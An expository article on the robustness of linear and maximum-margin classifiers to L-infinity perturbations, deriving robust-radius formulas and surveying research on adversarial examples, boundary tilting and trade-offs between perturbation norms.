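# Robustness of maximum-margin linear classifiers to L-infinity perturbations, and what an added non-linear projection step changes

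## Linear classifiers, perturbation balls and robust error

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by means of a weighted sum. An input is a vector, that is, a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The classifier consists of a weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ), with one weight per coordinate, and a single number b, the bias. Its score for x is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and its decision is the sign of the score: label +1 if the score is positive, label −1 if it is negative. Take w = (3, −1) and b = −2. The input (2, 1) has the score 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 and gets the label +1, while (0, 1) has the score −3 and gets −1.

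The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero. In two dimensions it is a line, in three dimensions a plane, and in n dimensions a hyperplane, which is a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions. The weight vector is perpendicular to the hyperplane and determines its tilt, while changing b shifts the hyperplane without tilting it. A training set is linearly separable if at least one hyperplane has all the +1 examples on one side and all the −1 examples on the other. Separable data have infinitely many such hyperplanes, because one can always tilt or shift the boundary slightly without reaching an example. They all classify the training set correctly but differ in how close they pass to the examples, which matters when someone may alter the input.

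Most of the research on altered inputs concerns images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a greyscale picture as a vector with one coordinate per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. Altering a picture x means adding a vector δ, the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. In most of this literature, an adversarial example is an input x + δ that is close to a correctly classified x but gets a wrong label.

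According to Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, researchers first studied adversarial robustness in spam filters and malware detectors. In 2013 Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, each with colleagues, published attacks on neural networks, as Goodfellow recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Szegedy's group found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify a picture.

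### Three ways to measure a change

"Close" needs a definition, and the usual ones come from norms, which assign a length to every vector. Three of them matter here:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary length.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the vector (3, −4) are 7, 5 and 4, respectively. Other texts, including *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), also call the corresponding distances Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev.

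The ball of radius ε around an input x contains all inputs within distance ε of x, and its shape depends on the norm. In the plane, the L2 ball is a disc. The L1 ball is a diamond with corners directly above, below, left and right of x. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the other. For the same x and ε, the diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. From here on, "epsilon-ball" alone means the L-infinity ball, which in n dimensions is a cube of side 2ε.

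The three shapes look rather alike in the plane, but not when there are many coordinates. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate has moved by the full ε, so the corner's L2 distance from the centre is ε√n. For an MNIST digit √n is 28, so with ε = 0.25 the corner lies at L2 distance 7 and L1 distance 196. An attacker who can use the whole cube therefore has far more room than one confined to an L2 ball of the same radius.

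Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which cuts off part of the cube for pictures with very dark or very bright areas. Leaving out this restriction simplifies the geometry and is cautious, because it can only give the attacker more options.

### Robust radius, certified radius and robust error

The robust radius of a correctly classified input x is its distance, in a stated norm, to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Strictly, this distance is an infimum, because points on the decision boundary have no label and differently labelled points can lie arbitrarily close to it. A ball growing around x touches the boundary when its radius reaches this distance.

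The distance from an input to a decision boundary depends on the norm. For example, an input x at the origin could face a vertical boundary, the line x₁ = 1.41, or a diagonal one, the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. An L2 ball around x is a disc, which touches either line at a radius of about 1.41. An L-infinity ball is a square, which also touches the vertical line at 1.41, but its corner touches the diagonal line at radius 1. An L-infinity perturbation must therefore be about 41 per cent larger to reach the vertical boundary than the diagonal one.

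For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the robust radius exactly. For most other classifiers, computing it exactly takes too much computation, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the radius cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that changes the label. A certified radius is a proven lower bound, meaning that no smaller perturbation changes the label. Certified L2 and L-infinity radii can be converted into each other. A cube of half-side ε in n dimensions fits inside a ball of radius ε√n, so a certified L2 radius of r gives a certified L-infinity radius of r/√n. On MNIST, where n = 784, this is r/28.

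A failed attack gives no bound on the robust radius. Carlini and Wagner showed this for defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defense had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, each for a different distance measure, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The robust radii had been small, but the earlier attacks were too weak to find these examples.

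Robust error turns the property of single inputs into a number for a whole classifier. It is the share of inputs for which at least one point of the epsilon-ball gets the wrong label. In the notation of Schmidt and colleagues, for a classifier f and a random input x with the true label y, it is the probability

P[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ].

The ball contains x itself, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as an error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that robust error is therefore never below ordinary error. Robust error can also be much higher. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression, a common way of fitting a linear classifier, to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. The classifier got 1.6% of the clean images wrong, and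 99% wrong when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the most harmful direction. That direction can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, so the 99% is the robust error, not just the success rate of one attack.

Published robust errors for neural networks are rarely exact. In the *VanillaBench* comparison (Bunzel, 2026), the strongest model for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) correctly classifies 93.6% of the clean test images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its robust error is therefore at least 24.72%. A better attack could raise this lower bound, and only certificates could establish an upper bound.

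The definition also assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the system, because it covers any harmful point in the ball and an attacker needs that knowledge to always find such a point when one exists. A white-box attack is a worst-case perturbation chosen with this knowledge, which includes w and b in the linear case and any processing step before the classifier. Goodfellow emphasizes who moves first. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks or design a step that removes them, and usually wins. In the white-box setting the defender commits first and the attacker adapts, which he considers the main reason the problem remained unsolved. Carlini and Wagner also argue that the assumption is realistic, because an attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs can train a substitute model on them, attack the substitute with full knowledge, and use the resulting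 perturbations against the original.

### Why L-infinity became the standard test

The earliest argument for the L-infinity norm comes from the precision of digital images. A picture with 8 bits per pixel stores 256 levels of brightness and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than the file format can record, which is a bound on the L-infinity norm of the change. Their second reason was that the norm reveals a weakness specific to inputs with many coordinates. The L-infinity size of a perturbation does not grow with the number of pixels, but its effect on a linear score can, because many tiny changes add up.

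Taken literally, the precision argument covers only changes of less than one brightness level. The usual test on CIFAR-10 uses ε = 8/255, which is eight levels, and the MNIST experiment used ε = 0.25, which is about 64 levels. The same paper justifies the MNIST changes separately, on the grounds that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits.

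Goodfellow later gave a different rationale, which does not require the change to be small or invisible. Testing a classifier on images outside the data set requires correct labels, and having people label them all is slow and expensive. Instead, one can give every point in a ball around a known image that image's label. The ball should be as large as possible without containing an image that truly belongs to another class, and some norms allow this better than others. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them resemble 7s. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel turned a 4 into a noisy 4 at L2 distance 4.8, yet the data contain a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball large enough to contain the noisy 4 may therefore also contain a 9. In the L-infinity norm, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is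 0.76 apart. The cap on each pixel prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke. Goodfellow restricted the claim to object recognition in images and conceded that L1 can do better in other examples. He mainly wanted to discourage the use of L2.

Habit is also much of the reason researchers use the L-infinity ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the set of allowed perturbations an explicit part of the problem, so that one could ask for a guarantee over the entire set. They chose the L-infinity ball as a "natural notion" that others had recently studied, and left better measures of similarity to future research. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers, of which 27 measured attacks with norms on pixels. Half of the 27 did so because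 other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. The convention persists on the public leaderboard RobustBench, where 166 of the 186 models Bunzel examined belong to L-infinity tracks and the other 20 to an L2 track. The L-infinity tracks use ε = 8/255 for the small CIFAR images and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs.

The L-infinity norm is a poor model of what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can move a picture a long way in any of these norms while leaving it looking the same. If a sharp black edge moves across a white pixel, the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. A change can also be noticeable even when the distance is small. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial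 Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary", because human observers respond to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested how visible perturbations are at customary values of ε. Twenty-six volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and tried to pick out the altered one. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. These perturbations all came from one attack on face photographs, so the threshold may well differ for other attacks and images. Measurements in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) point to a similar range. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, its attack at 8/255 scored 0.067, close to the score for a harmless two-pixel crop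 (0.074) and well above that for a near-lossless JPEG copy (0.006).

Some researchers think a limit of 8/255 allows the attacker too large a change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors recognise nearly all images that AutoAttack has altered at this strength, and concludes that the test is unrealistic. Goodfellow also expects real attackers to ignore the norm ball, which he calls a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard. A result about epsilon-balls is a precise statement about cubes, and its value in an application depends on whether the changes to be feared there resemble small, independent changes to every coordinate.

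### The two questions

Under this convention, each training example sits at the centre of a cube of side 2ε, and a linear classifier withstands all perturbations of size ε on the training set if every cube lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary. The standard support vector machine picks the hyperplane that leaves room for the largest L2 balls. As the example of the vertical and the diagonal line suggests, this need not be the hyperplane that leaves room for the largest cubes.

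The other question is whether a map placed before the classifier can enlarge the cubes, for example by rounding each pixel to black or white or replacing the input with the most similar known example. The combined rule is no longer linear in the original input, so its boundary can bend around the data, unlike a hyperplane. Schmidt and colleagues proved that rounding helps in a simple model of data with two-valued coordinates. In that model, linear classifiers need many more training examples to achieve low robust error than low ordinary error, and rounding each coordinate before applying the linear rule removes the difference. If a map sends a whole cube to a single point, an attacker cannot change the classification by moving the input within that cube. But a map can also make the classifier less robust by sending two neighbouring inputs to points far apart, and a white-box attacker knows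 where it does so.

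## The L-infinity distance from a point to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, the robust radius of a correctly classified input x in the L-infinity norm is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁,

the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The more familiar L2 formula has the same numerator but divides by ‖w‖₂. The proof is short, and it also yields the most harmful perturbation.

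### Proof of the formula

Suppose x has a positive score s = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score to s + w·δ, so the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as possible while no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Hölder's inequality limits how far the score can move. Here it amounts to replacing every |δᵢ| by the largest of them:

|w·δ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ‖δ‖∞ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ‖δ‖∞ ‖w‖₁.

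If ‖δ‖∞ is below s/‖w‖₁, the score therefore changes by less than s and stays positive. This makes s/‖w‖₁ a certified radius.

The robust radius is also no larger than this. The attacker can choose δ = −ε·sign(w), where sign(w) has 1 for each positive weight, −1 for each negative weight and 0 for each zero weight. Each product wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, so the score falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁. It reaches zero at ε = s/‖w‖₁ and is negative for any larger ε. If the original score is negative, the attacker adds ε·sign(w) instead, and the same argument applies.

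The classifier with w = (3, −1) and b = −2 gives the input (2, 1) a score of 3. Its weights have L1 norm 4, so the input's L-infinity distance from the boundary is 3/4. Moving the input by (−0.75, +0.75) puts it on the boundary at (1.25, 1.75), where the score is 3.75 − 1.75 − 2 = 0.

Zhao gives the general rule that if the Lp norm measures the perturbation, the denominator is the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This dual norm is the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. L2 is its own dual. The dual of L1 is L-infinity, because an attacker with a limited total change affects the score most by changing only the coordinate with the largest weight. In the example, the L2 radius is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the L1 radius is 3/3 = 1.

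Multiplying w and b by the same positive number scales every score but changes neither the decisions nor the radius, so a high score alone does not show robustness. The harmful direction is the same for all inputs of a class, which makes robust error easy to compute. It is the share of inputs whose score, counted as positive when it favours the true label, is less than ε‖w‖₁. For other classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which replaces w with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For neural networks, this only approximates the most harmful perturbation.

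### Corners, edges and faces

Geometrically, the formula describes a cube that grows around x until it meets the hyperplane. When all weights are non-zero, the cube first touches the hyperplane at a single corner, which lies in the direction −sign(w) from x if the score is positive. A zero weight means the hyperplane runs parallel to that coordinate axis, so the attacker can change that coordinate without affecting the score. In three dimensions, the cube touches the plane along an edge if one weight is zero, and with a face if two are.

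The nearest point to x on the hyperplane in the L2 norm is reached by moving from x parallel to w. The vectors w and sign(w) are parallel only when all non-zero weights have the same absolute value. Otherwise, the nearest point in the L2 norm is not a nearest one in the L-infinity norm.

### How far the two distances can differ

Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and has equal positive weights with ‖w‖₂ = 1. Each weight is then 1/28, and the L1 norm is 784/28 = 28. An image with a score of 2.8 lies at L2 distance 2.8 from the boundary but at L-infinity distance 0.1. Both distances are the size of the same perturbation, which lowers every pixel by 0.1. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.1/28, but the 784 reductions add up to 2.8.

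With all the weight on one pixel instead, both norms of w are 1, and a score of 2.8 corresponds to a distance of 2.8 in either norm. These are the two extremes. For every weight vector,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n ‖w‖₂.

The left inequality holds because squaring the sum of the |wᵢ| gives the sum of their squares plus cross terms that are never negative. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The L-infinity distance is therefore at most the L2 distance and at least 1/√n of it. The two distances are equal when only one weight is non-zero, and the L2 distance is √n times the L-infinity distance when all weights have the same absolute value. If k weights are equal and the rest are zero, the factor is √k.

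Typical dense weight vectors are close to the unfavourable extreme. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that for a weight vector with a random direction, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ approaches √(2/π)·√n, about 0.8√n, as n grows. For 784 inputs this is roughly 22. Choosing a separating hyperplane with weights concentrated on fewer inputs can therefore increase the L-infinity radius, provided the scores shrink by a smaller factor than the L1 norm.

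Restricting pixels to the interval from 0 to 1 can increase the distance but never decrease it. Attacks usually enforce the restriction by clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest permitted value (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). For a linear classifier, the clipped sign(w) perturbation is still the worst case, because each pixel contributes to the score separately.

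The effect can be large. Suppose 588 of the 784 pixels in the example are already black and the other 196 have values of at least 0.4. The attacker wants to darken every pixel but can darken only these 196. Each must fall by 0.4 to lower the score by 2.8, so the radius rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

When Szegedy's group discovered adversarial examples for neural networks, researchers suspected that the networks' extreme non-linearity was the cause, perhaps together with overfitting. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that linearity was the cause instead. They start from the precision argument for the L-infinity norm, which is that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the file format to record. But a linear score does respond to such changes, and the sign(w) direction makes the response as large as possible. If m is the average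 absolute weight, the score changes by εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. They conclude that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. They compare this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal aligned with its weights even when the picture contains much stronger ones.

To extend the argument to neural networks, they need the further premise that networks behave almost linearly around an input. They point out that designers favour nearly linear components because these are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method tests this premise, since it should work well if the premise is true. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

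The attack's success is evidence that the gradient points in a harmful direction, but it does not establish that the network is linear between the original and perturbed inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding where networks switch from one linear piece to another along a line through the input. The fast-gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than random directions did, and the original and perturbed inputs lay in different pieces. This contradicts the strict premise of linearity. A weaker version could still hold, in which the slopes of successive pieces are similar enough for their effects to add up.

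### Why dimension alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument even for linear classifiers. The change in the score grows with n, but so does the score if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the two, which is what matters, therefore stays constant.

They tested the objection on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51. Linear support vector machines had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits required perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by √n, these are 0.16 and 0.155, so the typical change per pixel was almost the same. The new pixels were interpolated from the old ones and carried the same signal, apart from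 some added noise. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that more dimensions always make linear classifiers more vulnerable, but it gives little evidence about inputs whose extra coordinates carry no signal.

The distance formula makes the objection more precise. If z is any point on the boundary, then w·z + b = 0, and the robust radius of x can be written as

|w₁(x₁ − z₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − zₙ)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

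Apart from the signs, this is a weighted average of the coordinate differences between x and z. The average shrinks when added terms are small or cancel one another, not merely because there are more of them.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. With exactly equal weights, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, so the L-infinity radius is 0.5 despite the 10,000 dimensions. No classifier could achieve a larger radius for both classes, because the black and white halves are only 1 apart in L-infinity distance.

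Dimension also has another effect, which an example of Zhao's shows. Many independent coordinates each have mean η in one class, mean −η in the other, and variance 1. With 784 such coordinates and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only one of them is wrong 46% of the time. Giving every coordinate a weight of 1/28 produces scores with mean 2.8 and standard deviation 1 in the positive class, and the error falls to about 0.3%. But shifting each coordinate by 0.1 toward the other class moves the mean score to zero and raises the error to 50%, and a shift of 0.2 raises it to 99.7%. Adding more coordinates would lower the ordinary error further but leave the radius of a typical input at about 0.1. High dimension thus allows a classifier to be very accurate while relying on differences that a small perturbation can erase, and the objection does not refute this part of the linear explanation.

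Choosing different weights cannot always solve this problem. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved an upper bound on the average L2 distance to the boundary for all linear classifiers. For two equally common classes and b = 0, the bound is half the distance between the class means plus a term proportional to the error rate. If the means are close, an accurate linear classifier must therefore have small L2 distances on average, and its L-infinity distances are no larger.

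Their example uses pictures of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small brightness a to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by overall brightness, but its L-infinity radius is only a. For four-pixel pictures, a quadratic classifier can instead detect the line's orientation, and its L2 radius is about 0.71 however small a is. The low robustness here comes from the restriction to linear rules, since the classes are far apart.

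### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose a different cause. Real data occupy only a thin part of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still lie very close to the data if it is tilted in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The weights (1, 0) separate them with an L-infinity radius of 1. The weights (1, 9) tilt the boundary but give the same scores, because the second coordinate is always zero in the data. The numerator of the distance formula therefore stays the same, while the denominator, the L1 norm of the weights, rises from 1 to 10 and the radius falls to 0.1. An attacker can exploit the tilt by changing the second coordinate.

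Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle θ between w and the line joining the two class means. When θ is zero and the boundary passes halfway between the means, the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* shows that if the classes have equally many examples, the average L2 distance to the boundary, with distances for misclassified examples counted as negative, is half the distance between the means times cos θ. This average approaches zero as θ approaches a right angle.

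Tilting the boundary may hardly change the error rate. Tanay and Griffin calculated that, for normally distributed data whose variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of that in the other, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the tilting direction is perpendicular to the line between the means, the same increase reduces the distance from the means to the boundary by a factor of more than six.

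Tilting the boundary can let a learning algorithm fit a few awkward training examples. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the pictures in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. A soft-margin support vector machine, which is allowed to misclassify some training examples, did not fit most of the noise and had a tilt of about 3°. A hard-margin one, which must classify every training example correctly, did so with a tilt of about 87°. Barely visible perturbations could then change its decisions on ordinary pictures.

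Weakening the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) increased the tilt from about 4° to 83° on the MNIST 3s and 7s. Test error was lowest in between, so the strongest tilts came with overfitting. The penalty helped only when it acted on the original pixel values. After the data was rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, a classifier with 1.5% test error could be fooled by a change of about 10⁻¹⁸, partly because rounding errors had given a tiny variance to some directions in which the data did not vary.

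These experiments show that tilting can cause small radii in linear classifiers, but radii can also be small without it. In the example with 784 faint signals, the equal weights point exactly along the line between the class means, so the tilt is zero, yet the typical L-infinity radius is still only 0.1. Tanay and Griffin allow for such cases and distinguish them from those due to overfitting. They also hypothesize that neural networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, based on the similar, noise-like appearance of the perturbations.

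### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A linear classifier can be very sensitive to the sign(w) perturbation but barely affected by random noise of the same size. If every coordinate moves up or down by ε at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The total change has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, compared with ε‖w‖₁ in the worst case. In the 784-input example with ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, while the score must change by 2.8 to reach the boundary. A random perturbation reaches it only if all 784 changes move the score toward it, which has probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10²³⁶.

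Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version for the L2 norm. They defined robustness to noise as the largest length a random perturbation can have while changing the label with at most a chosen small probability. For every linear classifier, this length exceeds the worst-case distance by a factor of order √n. For a probability of 1% and n = 784, their constants give a factor between about 9 and 30. In an experiment on MNIST 4s and 5s, scaled to unit length, a linear support vector machine had an average worst-case distance of 0.08, compared with 0.97 for random noise. The classifier therefore tolerated random changes larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest training image of the other digit, which was 0.72.

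In the L-infinity norm, the gap depends on the weights. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, Franceschi and colleagues found a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is also the ratio of the L2 distance to the L-infinity distance. A classifier that uses a single coordinate has no gap beyond a constant, because noise in one dimension can point in only two directions. For a random weight vector, the factor is again of order √n. Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

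Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of a large robust radius, and training on such noise may do little to enlarge it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The fast gradient sign method still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on the method's own perturbations reduced the error rate under this attack to 17.9%.

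## Maximum-margin classifiers and the norm of the margin

The distance formula turns the search for a robust linear classifier into an optimisation problem. The training set has N examples x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ with labels y₁, …, y_N, each +1 or −1. The score of example j is yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b), which is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly. Dividing the score by ‖w‖₁ gives the example's robust radius in the L-infinity norm, and the smallest of the N radii is the classifier's L-infinity margin.

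### Three forms of the same problem

For linearly separable data, these three problems have the same solutions, apart from the scale of w and b:

- **Largest tolerated ε:** find the linear classifier that labels every point of every training example's epsilon-ball correctly for the largest possible ε.
- **Largest margin:** among classifiers with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, find the one whose smallest score yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b) is largest.
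- **Smallest norm:** among classifiers with yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, find the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates this equivalence from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

The proof only needs rescaling. The most harmful perturbation of size ε lowers each score by ε‖w‖₁, so a classifier tolerates ε exactly when every score is greater than ε‖w‖₁. The scale of w and b is arbitrary, so we can set ‖w‖₁ = 1. A classifier then tolerates ε exactly when its smallest score exceeds ε, so the most robust classifier is the one whose smallest score is largest. (Strictly, ε can only approach this score, because a cube touches the boundary when the two are equal.) We can instead scale w and b so that the smallest score is 1. The margin is then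 1/‖w‖₁, which is largest when the norm is smallest.

The same argument works for any perturbation norm if its dual norm replaces the L1 norm of w. The standard hard-margin support vector machine solves the smallest-norm problem with ‖w‖₂ and therefore has the largest L2 margin. Getting the largest L-infinity margin requires minimising ‖w‖₁ instead. This is a linear program, because each weight can be written as the difference of two non-negative numbers whose sum is then minimised. Linear programs have solutions at corners of the feasible region, so some solution has at most N non-zero weights, however many coordinates the input has.

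The L-infinity solution need not be unique. If the data are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), any non-negative weights that add up to 1 give an L-infinity margin of 1, but only equal weights maximise the L2 margin.

With n coordinates, the support vector machine achieves at least 1/√n of the best L-infinity margin possible for a linear classifier. This is because its L-infinity margin is at least 1/√n of its L2 margin, which is the largest of any linear classifier. No linear classifier has an L-infinity margin above this largest L2 margin. For 784 pixels, the bound guarantees only 1/28 of the best possible L-infinity margin.

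### The distance between the convex hulls

Geometrically, the largest L-infinity margin of a linear classifier is half the L-infinity distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, which in the plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose a hyperplane has all the cubes of half-side ε around the +1 examples on its positive side. That side is convex, so it also contains the cube of the same size around every point in the convex hull of those examples. The same argument applies to the −1 examples on the negative side, so the classifier has to separate the two hulls after each has grown by ε in every coordinate. If the hulls are more than 2ε apart in L-infinity distance, the enlarged hulls are disjoint, closed, bounded and convex, so by the separating hyperplane theorem some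 hyperplane lies strictly between them. If they are at most 2ε apart, the midpoint between their closest points belongs to both enlarged hulls, so no hyperplane can separate them.

This gives a simple way to prove that a classifier is optimal. Half the L-infinity distance between any point in one hull and any point in the other is an upper limit on the margin, so a classifier that reaches such a limit has the largest possible margin. The same proof works for L2 with balls in place of cubes.

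The convex hulls of two classes can be much closer together than their examples. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. Points from different classes are 1 apart in L-infinity distance, but both hulls contain (0.5, 0.5), so no linear classifier can separate the classes, although a non-linear one can.

### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

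An example with two training points shows how far the L2 and L-infinity solutions can differ. Let v have one coordinate of 1 and 100 coordinates of 0.1, and suppose v has the label +1 and −v the label −1. The norms of v are

‖v‖₁ = 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11, ‖v‖₂ = √(1 + 100 × 0.01) = √2, ‖v‖∞ = 1.

Each hull is a single point and their difference is 2v, so the best margins are 11 in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. Three different weight vectors reach them, all with b = 0:

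| Weights | L1 margin | L2 margin | L-infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first coordinate | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Proportional to v | 2 | **1.41** | 0.18 |
| All equal | **11** | 1.09 | 0.11 |

The support vector machine's solution is w = v. Its score for v is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, which gives an L2 margin of 2/√2 and an L-infinity margin of 2/11. The attacker lowers every coordinate of v by 2/11, or about 0.18. The strong coordinate falls to 0.82, while the weak ones change sign and become −0.08. Together, the weak coordinates now contribute −0.82 to the score, which cancels the strong coordinate's contribution. A classifier that ignores the weak coordinates has an L2 margin about 30% smaller but tolerates L-infinity perturbations 5.5 times as large.

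This example is close to the worst case for two opposite points. The ratio of the best L-infinity margin to that of the L2 solution is ‖v‖₁‖v‖∞/‖v‖₂², which is at most (1 + √n)/2, or 5.52 for n = 101. If all coordinates of v have the same absolute value, the ratio is 1 and the support vector machine achieves the best L-infinity margin. The choice of norm therefore matters most when v has a few large coordinates and many small ones.

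### The conflict with L1 robustness

The table also shows that the best classifier for L-infinity perturbations is the worst of the three for L1 perturbations. An attacker can fool it by changing just one coordinate by a little more than 1. The classifier with equal weights spreads its decision over all the coordinates and tolerates a total change of almost 11.

No classifier, linear or non-linear, can avoid this conflict entirely. The point (−1, 0.1, …, 0.1) has the strong coordinate of −v and the weak coordinates of v. An L1 perturbation of size 2 turns v into this point, and an L-infinity perturbation of size 0.2 turns −v into it. One of the two attacks therefore succeeds whatever label the classifier gives this point.

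Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a trade-off between L-infinity and L1 robustness for a model of random data. In their model, the first coordinate equals the label with a fixed probability of at least one half. Each of the n other coordinates has variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, with η proportional to 1/√n. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate keeps its accuracy under any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an L1 perturbation of size 1 defeats it. A classifier that sums the other coordinates resists L1 perturbations of order √n but fails when each coordinate shifts by 2η. For every classifier, the average of the robust errors under L-infinity perturbations of size 2η and L1 perturbations of size 2 is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

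The two attacks again give the altered inputs from different classes the same distribution. One reverses the first coordinate of the +1 inputs, a change of size 2 in the L1 norm. The other raises the remaining coordinates of the −1 inputs by 2η, a change of size 2η in the L-infinity norm. Any rule that is often right about the altered inputs from one class is therefore often wrong about those from the other.

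For a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing L-infinity and L1 perturbations. If the attacker uses a fraction β of the L-infinity budget ε∞ and a fraction 1 − β of the L1 budget ε₁, the score falls by at most βε∞‖w‖₁ + (1 − β)ε₁‖w‖∞. This bound is a weighted average of the largest drops each attack can cause alone, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

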